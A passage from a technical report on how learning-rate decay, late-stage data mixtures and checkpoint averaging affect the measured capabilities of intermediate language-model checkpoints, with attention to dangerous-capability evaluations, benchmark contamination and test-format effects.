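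The best share of a run to spend on decay could depend on the run's length, which might explain why 10% was enough in one study and longer was better in another. *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (2026) derives such a dependence in one regime of a theoretical model, where the best share for a run of $n$ steps is proportional to $n^{-\kappa}$, with $\kappa$ between 0 and ½. If $\kappa$ were 0.2 and the best share for one run were 20%, the best share for a run ten times longer would be about 13%. The best number of decay steps would still grow, though more slowly than the run. A decay copied from a small experiment to a longer run could therefore be too short if the number of steps is copied, or needlessly long if the share is copied.

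### Larger models

Liu and colleagues provide evidence from a model of more realistic size, with 8 billion weights. During training, they split off three copies and decayed each copy's learning rate to zero, ending at about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens. Each decay lasted 100,000 steps, or about 0.21 trillion tokens, which was 10% of the first copy's run and about 3% of the last copy's. They kept the data mixture the same during the decays. Scores on two suites of general benchmarks rose rapidly each time, which shows that the effect also occurs in a model a hundred times the size of Grigorev's and after trillions of tokens.

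They then moved the main run to a corpus with more mathematics and code. After about 10 trillion tokens they began another decay, and scores again rose sharply. The gains were especially large on GSM8K and on a set of hard reasoning problems that the model answers by writing out its steps. These tasks resemble many dangerous-capability tests more closely than a multiple-choice quiz does, because one mistake can spoil the result. Decay might therefore raise scores more on a long simulated intrusion than on a biology quiz, although gains in grade-school mathematics are weak evidence about hacking.

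It is unclear whether the drop grows or shrinks with model size. Liu and colleagues plot benchmark scores but give no losses for the three decayed copies, so their results cannot be compared with Grigorev's 0.063. *MiniCPM* shows sharp drops for models with 1.2 billion and 2.4 billion weights, but those runs also changed the data during decay. In Kim and colleagues' theory, the noise part grows with model size if the learning rate stays fixed. But developers often lower the rate and enlarge the batch as models grow, and both changes reduce the noise. A developer of a frontier model therefore has no good reason to assume that its drop will be the same size as one measured on a small model.

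### Converting the drop into training tokens

A loss of 0.063 nats means little on its own, so it helps to ask how much extra training would buy the same improvement. The usual tool is the Chinchilla formula, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. For a completed run with $N$ weights and $D$ tokens, it is

$$L(N,D)=1.69+\frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}}+\frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}.$$

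The first term is the loss that no amount of training removes, the second comes from the limited size of the model, and the third from the limited data. Only the third changes when the same model trains for longer. For a model with 1 billion weights and 100 billion tokens, it equals $410.7/(10^{11})^{0.28}=0.3416$. To lower the loss by 0.063, a longer run has to bring this term down to 0.2786, which takes

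$$\frac{D'}{D}=\left(\frac{0.3416}{0.2786}\right)^{1/0.28}\approx 2.07$$

times the tokens, or about 207 billion.

Besiroglu and colleagues re-fitted the formula in 2024, in *Chinchilla Scaling*, after finding problems with the original estimates. Their data term is $2085.43/D^{0.3658}$, which is 0.1974 at 100 billion tokens. The same calculation then gives

$$\left(\frac{0.1974}{0.1344}\right)^{1/0.3658}\approx 2.86.$$

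A factor of two or three matters to a developer who schedules tests by effective compute, because a checkpoint and a finished model with the same nominal effective compute could actually be one or more scheduled tests apart.

The reverse calculation, which is closer to a tester's problem, finds the length of a completed run that would match a raw checkpoint's loss. If a raw checkpoint at 100 billion tokens has a loss 0.063 above that of a completed run of the same length, its loss matches that of a completed run of about 55 billion tokens using the original constants, or 47 billion using the re-fitted ones.

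These estimates are sensitive to the choice of constants, to rounding, and most of all to the length of the run. Across the range of loss drops that rounding allows, the original formula gives 1.7 to 2.5 times the tokens and the re-fit gives 2.1 to 4.0. The next table shows the multiple of tokens needed to lower the loss by 0.063 at different run lengths, assuming that the drop is the same at every length.

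| Tokens in the run | Original constants | 2024 re-fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion (Grigorev's test runs) | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 100 billion | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| 1 trillion | 4.7 | 40 |
| 10 trillion | 52 | No number is enough |

At the scale where Grigorev measured the drop from decay, both formulas equate the drop to about 20% more tokens. Their estimates diverge in longer runs, because the data term shrinks towards zero and a fixed drop of 0.063 becomes a larger share of it. At 10 trillion tokens, the re-fitted data term is only 0.037, so even unlimited data could not produce a drop of 0.063. Either the drop from decay is smaller in such long runs or the formula no longer applies, and a developer cannot tell which without measuring the drop on its own model.

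The example also puts a loss measured in one setting into a formula fitted in another. Hoffmann and colleagues used different text and a different tokenizer, both of which affect the loss per token. A factor of "two or three" fairly illustrates why decay matters, but a safety policy should not use it as a correction.

### When the ranking survives

A raw checkpoint can correctly show which of two models is ahead even when it poorly predicts the level a model will reach. Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, tested this while studying how long warmup should last. They trained a model with 100 million weights at six peak learning rates, with several warmup lengths for each. At five points between 8,000 and 128,000 updates, they copied the runs and lowered the copies' learning rate to zero over 5,000 updates. They then checked whether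 the warmup lengths ranked the same by validation loss before and after decay.

Of 223 pairs of runs, 202 (about 91%) kept their order after decay. The warmup length with the lowest loss before decay still had the lowest loss afterward in 22 of 30 comparisons. Compared with the best choice after decay, choosing the warmup length that was best before decay raised the loss by at most 0.009 nats at any single learning rate, and by less than 0.002 nats on average at each of the five points.

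This is encouraging for comparisons between closely matched runs, but the study tested an easy case. Each comparison used the same model, data and peak learning rate, and every run had finished warmup, so all the runs were taking steps of the same size when decay began. The river-valley account implies that they carried about the same excess loss, which cancels when the runs are compared. Topollai and Choromanska also used only one random seed.

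Decay could easily change the order of runs at different learning rates. Suppose run A has reached a river height of 2.40 with an excess of 0.06, and run B, at half the learning rate, has reached 2.42 with an excess of 0.03. Their measured losses are 2.46 and 2.45, so B looks better. If decay removes the excess from both, A's loss will be lower by 0.02. A new model and its predecessor often differ in learning rate, batch size and architecture together, so the 91% figure is of little use for comparing them. The order can also change after decay, as it did when Yano and colleagues fine-tuned their models. Even if the order never changed, it wouldn't show whether the new model will finish above a fixed threshold.

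### Reading a checkpoint from a cosine run

Intermediate checkpoints from a cosine run have already had some of the benefit of decay, but it is hard to tell how much. At the midpoint of the cosine schedule described earlier, the learning rate is 56% of its peak, and it will end at 10%. If excess loss is proportional to the rate, the remaining decay will remove about 46% of the excess loss at the peak rate. Under the square law of Kim and colleagues, the figure is about 30%. Both estimates assume that the weights have had time to settle at each new rate.

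Score trends within a cosine run are also misleading. Between any two checkpoints, the model has seen more text and the learning rate has fallen, so the change in score combines learning with the removal of excess loss. In the stable phase of a WSD run, the excess loss is roughly constant, so the trend reflects learning. Stable-phase WSD checkpoints are therefore better for measuring how fast a capability is growing, even though each one understates the finished model's capability by more than a cosine checkpoint does.

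Liu and colleagues chose WSD partly to compare models at several token counts. They decayed the learning rate on copies of one stable run, which gave them completed models that shared the same history.

Comparisons across schedules are the easiest to get wrong. If the company's previous model used cosine and its new one uses WSD, a test at the same token count may make the new model look less capable than it is. *MiniCPM* faced a related problem in estimating scaling behaviour from the published loss curves of Llama 2, an older family of models from Meta. The cosine schedule had made the losses in the middle of each run higher than they would have been for completed runs of that length. The paper draws a straight line across the raised part of each curve to estimate what WSD would have achieved, and warns that the result is rough.

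## Estimating what the final data mixture adds

A raw checkpoint from the stable phase has not been trained on the final data mixture or gone through the decay. The data alone can have a large effect. In one controlled comparison, adding a small share of instruction data during decay more than doubled a model's score on grade-school mathematics. But most public measurements use general benchmarks, and it is often unclear whether the model learned something new or only became familiar with the test format.

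### What late data contains

*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek et al., 2026) lists the training data of Soofi S source by source. The model has 31.6 billion weights, about 3.2 billion of them active for each token. A German consortium trained it between March and May 2026, first on about 20 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate. The consortium then lowered the rate a hundredfold over 5 trillion tokens and continued at the low rate for another 1.58 trillion. Both later stages used the same new data mixture.

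| Kind of data | Stable phase (%) | Late mixture (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English web text | 50.3 | 36.4 |
| Code | 14.6 | 16.4 |
| Reasoning | 10.4 | 11.8 |
| Academic and encyclopedia text | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| German | 7.2 | 15.3 |
| Mathematics | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Instruction data | 3.5 | 8.5 |

Apart from German, the biggest relative increase is in instruction data, meaning requests paired with good answers, similar to the examples in post-training. The share of mathematics falls slightly, although the reasoning row also includes worked mathematics and science problems. Two sets of agent records supply about 5 billion of the 6.3 trillion tokens in the late mixture, or less than 0.1%. None of the listed sources is devoted to virology or computer intrusion, so any gain in those skills would have to come indirectly, through better programming and reasoning or from relevant pages in the general text.

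A gain measured with one data mixture is a poor guide to the gain from another, and developers' mixtures differ. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano has the same architecture as Soofi S, but mathematics makes up 12.5% of its late mixture, and reasoning and science problems another 22.3%. Singhal and colleagues midtrained a different Nemotron model mostly on software engineering data.

Changing the training data also makes the loss harder to interpret. The training loss of Soofi S dropped sharply when the late phase began, and Droste and colleagues attribute the drop to the new dataset. Training loss is an average over the text being trained on, so if the new text is more predictable, the loss falls even when the model hasn't improved. To measure progress across the switch, a tester has to run checkpoints from before and after it on the same held-out text.

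### Why late data can outweigh its share

Many developers train with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. (The usual name for this shrinkage is weight decay, but it has nothing to do with lowering the learning rate.) If $\lambda$ is the strength of the shrinkage and $u_t$ the rescaled gradient, the update is

$$\theta_t=(1-\eta_t\lambda)\,\theta_{t-1}-\eta_t u_t.$$

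Each step removes a fraction $\eta_t\lambda$ of the existing weights and adds something new. The final weights are therefore a weighted sum of all the updates in a run of $T$ steps, in which update $i$ has the coefficient

$$c_i=\eta_i\lambda\prod_{j=i+1}^{T}(1-\eta_j\lambda).$$

The factor $\eta_i\lambda$ is larger for updates made at a high learning rate. The product is larger for later updates, because fewer subsequent steps have shrunk them. The most influential data therefore tends to come late in the run, but before the learning rate has fallen close to zero.

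The settings of Index-1.9B, a small Chinese-English model, show how strong the effect can be. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, give a peak learning rate of $5\times10^{-4}$, a shrinkage strength of 0.1 and batches of 4 million tokens. The learning rate falls to 1% of its peak over the last 400 billion of 2.8 trillion tokens, which is about 100,000 steps. If it falls in a straight line, everything from before the decay keeps a combined share of

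$$\prod_{\text{decay}}(1-\eta_j\lambda)\approx e^{-2.5}\approx 0.08.$$

Updates from the decay phase make up the other 92%, although the phase covers only 14% of the tokens. With an exponential decay over the same range, their share would still be about 66%. Many late updates probably just rebuild what the shrinkage removes, so these figures are not shares of knowledge, but they explain how a modest amount of late data can change a model substantially.

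Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, tested whether position matters in practice. They took a finished model with weights $\theta_T$, ran it over its own training batches $B_t$ in their original order, and plotted the loss:

$$L_{\text{re}}(t)=L(B_t;\theta_T).$$

A training re-evaluation curve shows the finished model's loss on each training batch, in the order the batches were seen. Where the curve is low, the finished model still predicts that batch unusually well. Loss on early batches tends to be about the same as on text the model has never seen, because later training has overwritten most of what it learned from them.

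In their main experiment, they trained models with 610 million weights on 45 billion tokens of general text and 5 billion tokens of a code-rich blend. Each model received the blend in a different tenth of its run. Under all three learning-rate schedules, the model that received the blend where the curve was lowest did best on code-rich validation text. When the schedule cut the learning rate a hundredfold after 70% of the run, the best position for the blend was before the cut, even though the ordinary training loss kept falling afterwards. When the learning rate fell linearly to zero, the curve was lowest shortly before the end of the run.

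This may explain a puzzling result from Meta's Llama 3 models. When Meta finished their training on the practice problems of GSM8K and of MATH, a harder mathematics benchmark, the model with 8 billion weights improved strongly but the one with 405 billion did not. Bergsma and colleagues point out that the 405-billion model's learning rate fell from $8\times10^{-7}$ to zero over only 40 million tokens, and that each batch held 16 million, which makes about three updates. With a shrinkage strength of 0.1, the coefficients of those updates would add up to roughly one ten-millionth. The model therefore had almost no chance to learn from the new problems, so its result is weak evidence that very large models gain little from late data.

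Bergsma and colleagues worked this out from the published settings without retraining the large model, which may also have had less to learn from such problems. Even so, the Llama 3 result is weak evidence that a frontier model would gain little from trillions of tokens of late data at a higher learning rate.

### Separating the data from the decay

In the notation introduced earlier, where $S(A)$ is a checkpoint's score once it has received the ingredients $A$, the data adds

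$$S(\{\text{decay, data}\})-S(\{\text{decay}\})$$

to a model that will be decayed anyway. Measuring this takes two decays from the same checkpoint, one with the new data and one without.

Li and colleagues ran such a pair for instruction data. The report dates from 2026, but they probably trained Index-1.9B around 2024, since the newest models in the report's comparisons are from that year. Both runs started from the same stable-phase checkpoint and lasted 50,000 steps. In the "pure" run, the model trained on natural text with a higher concentration of books, papers, encyclopedias and professional writing than before. In the "boost" run, instruction data made up 7% of the mixture, and nothing else changed. At the main run's batch size, that is about 14 billion tokens, or 0.5% of the full training run.

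| Benchmark | Pure | Boost | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 43.75 | 51.21 | +7.46 |
| CMMLU (Chinese exam questions) | 42.35 | 49.79 | +7.44 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exam questions) | 43.61 | 52.41 | +8.80 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 42.75 | 59.57 | +16.82 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 61.61 | 78.86 | +17.25 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 63.21 | 57.80 | −5.41 |
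| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 12.81 | 28.89 | +16.08 |
| HumanEval (short programming problems) | 12.20 | 18.29 | +6.09 |

If the developers had tried to predict the finished model's scores by decaying the learning rate on a copy without instruction data, their predictions would have been 7 points too low on MMLU and 16 points too low on GSM8K. They report only one run with instruction data and one without, and the HumanEval gain is only ten problems out of 164. But the larger gains are hard to attribute to chance, particularly as seven of the eight benchmarks moved in the same direction.

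The comparison doesn't measure the full effect of the final data mixture, because the pure run had already switched to more curated text. Measuring the full contribution of late data requires another decay on exactly the data used in the stable phase. Even then, the result might not carry over to a different schedule. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues raised the proportion of curated data over the last 10% of training, under both WSD and cosine schedules. The WSD run with curated data had the best average benchmark score of the four runs, but under cosine, the curated data made the score slightly worse. Li and colleagues suspect that the model needs time to adapt to new data and the learning rate at the end of a cosine run is too low for this, which fits the re-evaluation curves.

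For larger models, most available figures combine the effect of the data mixture with other effects. During the late phase of Soofi S, HumanEval rose by 18.3 points and the science and mathematics part of MMLU by 9.0, through a combination of lower learning rates, new data and more tokens. These figures are useful for estimating how far a stable-phase checkpoint of a very similar model falls short, but adding them to a separate estimate for decay would count the decay twice.

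The same problem affects Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that participants trained together over the internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a main phase of 1.09 trillion tokens of web text, with the learning rate mostly on a cosine schedule. The team then raised the learning rate again and lowered it quickly over 14.2 billion tokens of a different data mixture. This mixture was about 27% instruction data, 20% synthetic web text, 15% code and 13% mathematics, and the rest was ordinary web text to limit forgetting. Because the learning rate and the data changed together, comparing the model before and after this phase can't separate their effects.

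After pretraining, Covenant-72B scored 67.1 on MMLU's exam questions and 80.6 on HellaSwag. K2, which is similar in size and had somewhat more training, scored lower on MMLU (65.5) and higher on HellaSwag (82.9), the same pattern as in the Index pair. Lidin and colleagues suspect that differences in data and training recipe explain most of Covenant-72B's lower scores. But the models differ in so many ways that this comparison is at most weak evidence for an effect of late data.

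Late training can also include a separate stage for long documents. Soofi S received about 100 billion tokens of long-context training, and Nemotron 3 Nano received a comparable 121 billion. On a test that requires finding the most frequent words in a long text, the two models performed equally well up to 32,000 tokens. Between 256,000 and a million tokens, Soofi S scored about 3%, while Nemotron 3 Nano stayed at 60–64%. Because the architectures are identical, Droste and colleagues attribute the gap to Soofi S's long-context data, which included nothing designed to teach retrieval or aggregation.

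An agent attempting a long intrusion also has to keep track of a growing record of commands and results, and a short stage near the end of training might determine whether it can. Such a stage can also hurt performance, as Olmo 3's late drop in mathematics scores showed.

### Proxies for dangerous capabilities

Public scores on dangerous-capability tests from just before and just after a change of data are hard to find. WMDP, a question set on knowledge relevant to misuse, is the natural source, but developers tend to publish one score per model. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), for example, reports that the coding model CWM scored 78.1% on the biology questions, with a margin of error of 2.3 points. This score allows comparison with other models but doesn't show when in training CWM acquired the knowledge. If independent scores from before and after a change of data each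 had that margin, they would need to differ by a little over 3 points for the difference to clearly exceed sampling error. Testing both checkpoints on the same questions makes smaller differences detectable.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence in *Deep Ignorance*, which studied whether removing biology text from training data keeps a model ignorant of potentially dangerous biology. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, then, in a late phase, on 50 billion tokens with a refreshed learning rate and more high-quality and specialised data.

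Their strict filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of biology terms. It removed 8.42% of documents from the main phase and 9.36% from the late phase, so the late data was slightly richer in relevant documents. In the lenient version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and returned some to the training data. The table shows accuracy on two versions of the WMDP biology questions. In the first, the prompt includes four answers and the model picks one. In the second, the prompt contains only the question, and the testers compare the probabilities the model assigns to each answer separately.

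| Filter in main phase | Filter in late phase | Four choices shown (%) | Choices hidden (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 |
| Strict | Strict | 35.4 | 24.4 |
| Strict | Lenient | 34.0 | 26.8 |
| Lenient | Lenient | 35.3 | 25.7 |
| Lenient | Strict | 36.8 | 25.2 |

Filtering clearly reduces the scores, but the effect of the late-phase filter shows no clear pattern. With the main phase held fixed, changing the late filter from strict to lenient raised accuracy by about half a point in one case and 2.3 points in the other when the choices were hidden, but lowered it by about 1.5 points when they were visible. Even the lenient filter removed about 5% of the late documents, presumably including most of the relevant ones, so these runs don't measure how much unfiltered late data adds. Measuring that would require a run with a filtered main phase and an unfiltered late phase, which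 is not one of the five combinations.

A more direct measurement would be easy to make, because O'Brien and colleagues released both the finished unfiltered model and its checkpoint at 500 billion tokens, before the late phase. Anyone can run the biology questions on both. Unlike the stage comparisons above, this would measure a dangerous-capability proxy. The result would still combine the effects of the learning rate and the data, and it would apply to a small model and a knowledge test.

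### New ability or familiarity with the test

A model may gain new knowledge from late training data or learn how to take tests. Instruction data in particular contains many questions followed by answers in a standard layout. The late mixture of Soofi S also included rewritten practice questions from 25 standard benchmarks.

The Index-1.9B results suggest that at least part of the gain is familiarity with the question format. Li and colleagues scored ARC and HellaSwag both by comparing the probabilities of the full answer texts and by comparing those of the answer letters, then reported the higher score. In their controlled pair, instruction data lowered the HellaSwag score by 5.4 points. Their two released models also differ in whether they saw instruction data during decay, and there the model with it scored 80.69 and the one without it 62.63. Instruction data is unlikely to have reduced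 common sense in the first pair and greatly increased it in the second. More likely, the released model trained on instruction data had learned to answer HellaSwag questions by letter and its experimental counterpart had not, but this is a guess because Li and colleagues give only the higher of the two scores.

The gains in mathematics and programming are harder to dismiss, because GSM8K and HumanEval require the model to write out a solution rather than choose a letter. Familiarity with the expected layout can still help, since an automatic marker has to find the final answer. Test settings can also hide an ability almost completely. In an early test, Soofi S scored 9.8 on a set of competition mathematics problems because the testers' settings cut off its longer solutions. After they removed a stopping rule and raised the length limit, the same weights scored 79.4. Late data often includes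 long worked solutions, so a limit that suits a stable-phase checkpoint could cut off a later checkpoint's answers and make the late data appear to reduce ability.

A model can evidently gain points on WMDP, too, through test-taking skill rather than more knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. For the four-choice scores in the table above, they dropped every question that three other models had all answered correctly from the choices alone, which left 868 of 1,273. The strictly filtered model still scored 35.4% on these, about 10 points above chance, but did no better than guessing when the choices were hidden. If a checkpoint's score rises after late data only when the choices are shown, the rise probably doesn't come from new knowledge.

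Leaked answers can produce a similar rise. After releasing their data, Droste and colleagues learned that the rewritten practice questions included items from GPQA, a science benchmark that exists only as a test set. Its publishers had labelled that set "train", and the selection software relied on that label. During the late phase, the model's score on the hardest part of GPQA rose from 32.3 to 43.4. The rise was gradual and no larger than some gains on unaffected benchmarks, so the developers did not notice the leak. A smooth curve across checkpoints therefore does not prove that a gain is genuine. Testers can keep dangerous-capability questions private, but they also have to check the late data for close copies.

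Another useful check is a test built to resist such leaks. Soofi S slightly outscores Nemotron 3 Nano on two well-known programming benchmarks, HumanEval (73.8 to 72.2) and MBPP. But it scores lower, 31.0 to 38.1, on LBPP, a programming benchmark designed with contamination in mind. This might reflect a real difference in the kinds of programming each model is good at. Still, a developer who had seen only the HumanEval and MBPP results would have formed the wrong idea of which model handles unfamiliar problems better.

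The short fine-tuning described earlier for comparing models can also separate familiarity with the test format from ability, if it uses harmless questions in that format. Suppose a stable-phase checkpoint scores 40 and a copy decayed with the late data scores 52. After the same fine-tuning, they score 49 and 53. The gap shrinks from 12 points to 4, so most of the original gap probably came from familiarity with the format.

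Missing knowledge is much harder to add. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on biology papers related to the test, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, and the knowledge was still hard to restore. Fine-tuning on unrelated text left their scores unchanged.

If a late gain is mostly familiarity, the earlier checkpoint scored low because the evaluation failed to elicit its full capability. The developer should then give that checkpoint the protections the higher score calls for, instead of waiting for the final model to reach that score. If the gain comes from leaked answers, the later score is too high, and a correction based on it will exaggerate how much other checkpoints' scores understate the capabilities of their successors.

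If the gain is in real ability, no prompt or brief fine-tuning would have revealed it in the earlier checkpoint, so a low score there can't rule out a dangerous final model, however careful the measurement. Someone who stole that checkpoint would also need the right data to reproduce the gain. But the developer can still decide what goes into the late mixture. If a checkpoint is already close to a threshold in biology, the developer can leave flagged biology text out of the remaining data, although this won't remove what the model has already learned.

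The distinction is less useful for agents. An agent that can't write valid tool commands can't break into any system, even though writing them may look like a matter of format. Tools can also make up for missing knowledge. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, filtered models did well on biology questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Late data that teaches a model to search for such passages could therefore increase the risk without changing its WMDP score, and only a test that gives the model a search tool would detect the increase.

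## Averaging checkpoints or decaying a copy before testing

Before testing a stable-phase checkpoint, a developer can recover some of the capability that learning-rate decay would have brought out. One way is to average the weights of several saved checkpoints, which takes no training. The other is to train a copy of one checkpoint with a falling learning rate while the main run continues. The studies that compare these methods measure loss or performance on general benchmarks, not dangerous capabilities.

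### Averaging the weights

An averaged checkpoint combines $K$ checkpoints from one run, weight by weight:

$$\bar\theta=\sum_{i=1}^{K}a_i\,\theta_i,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{K}a_i=1,$$

where $\theta_1$ is the oldest checkpoint and $\theta_K$ the newest. A simple average sets every coefficient $a_i$ to $1/K$. An exponential average favours recent checkpoints. It starts at $\theta_1$ and takes in each later checkpoint by the rule

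$$\bar\theta^{(i)}=\alpha\,\theta_i+(1-\alpha)\,\bar\theta^{(i-1)}.$$

With $\alpha=0.2$, the newest checkpoint counts for 20%, the one before it for 16% and the one before that for 12.8%. A third option increases the coefficients linearly, so the newest of ten checkpoints counts ten times as much as the oldest.

Averaging two neural networks can easily produce a bad one, because the loss between two good settings of the weights may be high. *ScheduleFree+* (2026) says the method "obviously shouldn't work", but that averaging checkpoints from late in a run is fairly stable. On the river-valley account, this is because checkpoints from one stable phase lie on both walls of the same valley, so their average lies near the river.

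The simple model of the valley also shows how many checkpoints to use. Suppose a raw checkpoint has an excess loss of $e$, and the river drops by $r$ between one checkpoint and the next. If the checkpoints' positions across the valley are independent, averaging $K$ of them divides the excess by $K$. But the average also lies $(K-1)/2$ checkpoints behind the newest one along the river. Measured from the river at the newest checkpoint, its loss is therefore

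$$\frac{e}{K}+\frac{r\,(K-1)}{2}.$$

In the earlier example, the excess is 0.08 nats and the river drops by 0.01 for every tenth of the run. If the checkpoints are a hundredth of the run apart, $r$ is 0.001, and averaging ten of them reduces the excess from 0.08 to $0.008+0.0045=0.0125$. The best number to average is about $\sqrt{2e/r}\approx 13$. Early in training, though, the loss falls much faster. If $r$ were 0.02, averaging ten checkpoints would give an excess of 0.098, which is worse than not averaging.

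*Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues at ByteDance, 2025) tested different spacings between averaged checkpoints on a model with 13 billion weights, 1.3 billion of them active. At 204 billion training tokens, averages of ten checkpoints 16 billion tokens apart and of six checkpoints 32 billion apart both scored below the raw checkpoint on general benchmarks. The ten-checkpoint average reached back to about 60 billion tokens, when the model was much weaker. The differences between spacings shrank as training went on.

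The best spacing between checkpoints grew with the size of the model. The ByteDance team recommends about 4 billion tokens for a model with 7 billion weights, 8 billion for one with 13 billion and 80 billion for one with 100 billion. The team links this to the larger batches that developers use for larger models. By the end of training, an average of three checkpoints scored nearly a point lower than an average of fifteen, and the team settled on ten. For the largest of these models, ten checkpoints span 720 billion tokens.

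The choice of coefficients mattered less. At 204 billion tokens, the straight-line coefficients did best, which fits the model above because they reduce the lag behind the newest checkpoint. Later in training, the simple, exponential and straight-line averages scored nearly the same.

### Coefficients that imitate a decay

A developer can also choose the coefficients to copy a particular decay. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WSM*, derive them by writing each checkpoint as the oldest one plus the movements that followed. Number the checkpoints from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_k$ and let $d_i=\theta_i-\theta_{i-1}$ be the movement during interval $i$. Then

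$$\bar\theta=\theta_0+\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\,d_i,\qquad w_i=\sum_{j=i}^{k}a_j.$$

The first movement is part of every checkpoint except the oldest, while the last is part of only the newest. Averaging therefore shrinks the later movements more, much as a falling learning rate would. A simple average of five checkpoints multiplies the four movements by 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which is a straight-line decay. To imitate another curve, the developer picks the multipliers $w_i$ and works backwards:

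$$a_k=w_k,\qquad a_i=w_i-w_{i+1}\ \ (1\le i<k),\qquad a_0=1-w_1.$$

The multipliers must lie between 0 and 1 and never increase. For the $1-\sqrt{x}$ curve with five checkpoints, $w_i=1-\sqrt{i/5}$ gives coefficients of about 0.45, 0.19, 0.14, 0.12 and 0.11, from oldest to newest. The oldest checkpoint has the largest coefficient because this curve cuts the learning rate sharply at the start. In contrast, *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), from SK Telecom, describes coefficients of the same name as favouring recent checkpoints. Anyone who publishes an averaged score should therefore list the coefficients used.

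Averaging imitates decay inexactly because the recorded movements come from a run at full learning rate. A decaying run would visit different weights and so compute different gradients. Suppose training halves the distance from the river in each interval, so three successive checkpoints are at distances of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Their simple average is at 0.583. A run that took the two steps at two-thirds and one-third strength would end at $\tfrac{2}{3}\times\tfrac{5}{6}\approx 0.556$.

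*QAM* (Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) corrects this error by replacing the three equal coefficients with 2/9, 5/9 and 2/9, which gives 0.556 exactly. This rule is exact for every quadratic loss under plain gradient descent. The paper also proves that no rule can be exact in general, because two different losses can produce the same checkpoints, with the same loss and gradient at each one, and still lead a decayed run to different endpoints. The proof covers noiseless training with small steps, where the unavoidable error shrinks with the cube of the step size, so it doesn't show that the error is large in a real run.

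### Gains in large training runs

The ByteDance team compared checkpoint averaging with learning-rate decay by splitting a 13-billion-parameter model's training run into two branches at 1.4 trillion tokens. Both branches trained on another 250 billion tokens, one at a constant learning rate and the other with decay. Early on, averages of the constant-rate checkpoints scored well above both branches, since the decaying branch still had a fairly high learning rate. By the end, the averages and the decayed model scored about the same on general benchmarks.

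The clearest gain over raw checkpoints came from a larger model with 100 billion weights, 10 billion of them active. Averaging raised its score on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, from 54.3 to 61.6. The 12 additional problems solved could partly be luck, but the 13-billion-weight model also improved, from 31.1 to 36.6, and most other benchmark scores rose too. Gains were smaller on tests where the larger models already scored near the top.

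*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), an NVIDIA report, describes checkpoint averaging throughout a 25-trillion-token training run. The model has 120 billion weights, 12 billion of them active. NVIDIA saved a checkpoint about every 25 billion tokens and used the $1-\sqrt{x}$ coefficients to average the checkpoints from the latest 125, 250 or 500 billion tokens. During the stable phase, the best of the three averages scored 2 to 4 points higher than the raw checkpoint on a mean of 12 general benchmarks.

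Picking the best of three inflates this gain somewhat. If the three averages were equally good and each score had an independent error of 1 point, the best score would be 0.85 points too high on average. The real bias is probably smaller because the averages share checkpoints, so their errors are related. In a safety test, overestimating a model's capability is also less harmful than underestimating it.

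The gain from averaging shrank as the learning rate fell over the last 5 trillion tokens, and had mostly disappeared by the end. The river-valley account predicts this, since checkpoints saved during decay already lie near the river. NVIDIA still chose an average over 500 billion tokens as the finished base model. Averaging may therefore have added almost nothing to a final model reported as "averaged", even though it would have changed the score by several points halfway through training.

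The averaged model's score is also direct evidence of the capabilities a thief could obtain. Someone who steals several checkpoints can average them without any training, so a developer deciding how to guard stored weights should treat the averaged model as if it already exists. This reasoning doesn't apply to someone who steals only one checkpoint.

### Where averaging falls short of decay

Averaging does worse when measured by loss. Hägele and colleagues averaged checkpoints from a model with 210 million weights trained at a constant learning rate. This lowered the loss greatly, but not as far as a real decay did. They found the same gap in models with 33 million to 360 million weights. *Through the River* (2025), by contrast, cites work in which a constant rate with an exponential average matched both cosine and WSD, particularly with large batches.

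Batch size might explain part of this disagreement. Hägele and colleagues used only about 100,000 tokens per batch, so their checkpoints had a lot of random error. But Tian and colleagues used batches of 16 million tokens and still found a gap in loss. They took a model with 16 billion weights that had trained on 10.2 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, then trained two copies on 400 billion tokens of high-quality data, one with decay and one at a constant rate. The copy with decay reached a loss of 0.675, and the average of checkpoints from the constant-rate copy reached 0.697. Averaging scored higher on general benchmarks, with 63.95 compared to 62.67 for decay.

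The choice between the methods depends on what the developer wants to measure. An averaged checkpoint can be a fair substitute for a decayed one on benchmarks, but a developer making forecasts from loss should not treat them as the same. Averaging's benchmark lead may be partly luck, because Tian and colleagues tried several averaging windows and compared the best checkpoint from each method. Averaging still scored higher after fine-tuning, at 64.07 versus 62.90 for decay.

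Averaging is also less effective as a substitute for a long decay. On a smaller model with 30 billion weights, NVIDIA again found that averaging beat a real decay when imitating decays of about 500 billion tokens, but it was no better at 1 trillion and 1.5 trillion tokens. A long averaging window includes much weaker checkpoints, whereas a long decay keeps training the model. NVIDIA tried only one set of coefficients and one checkpoint spacing, so a better averaging rule might recover some of the advantage.

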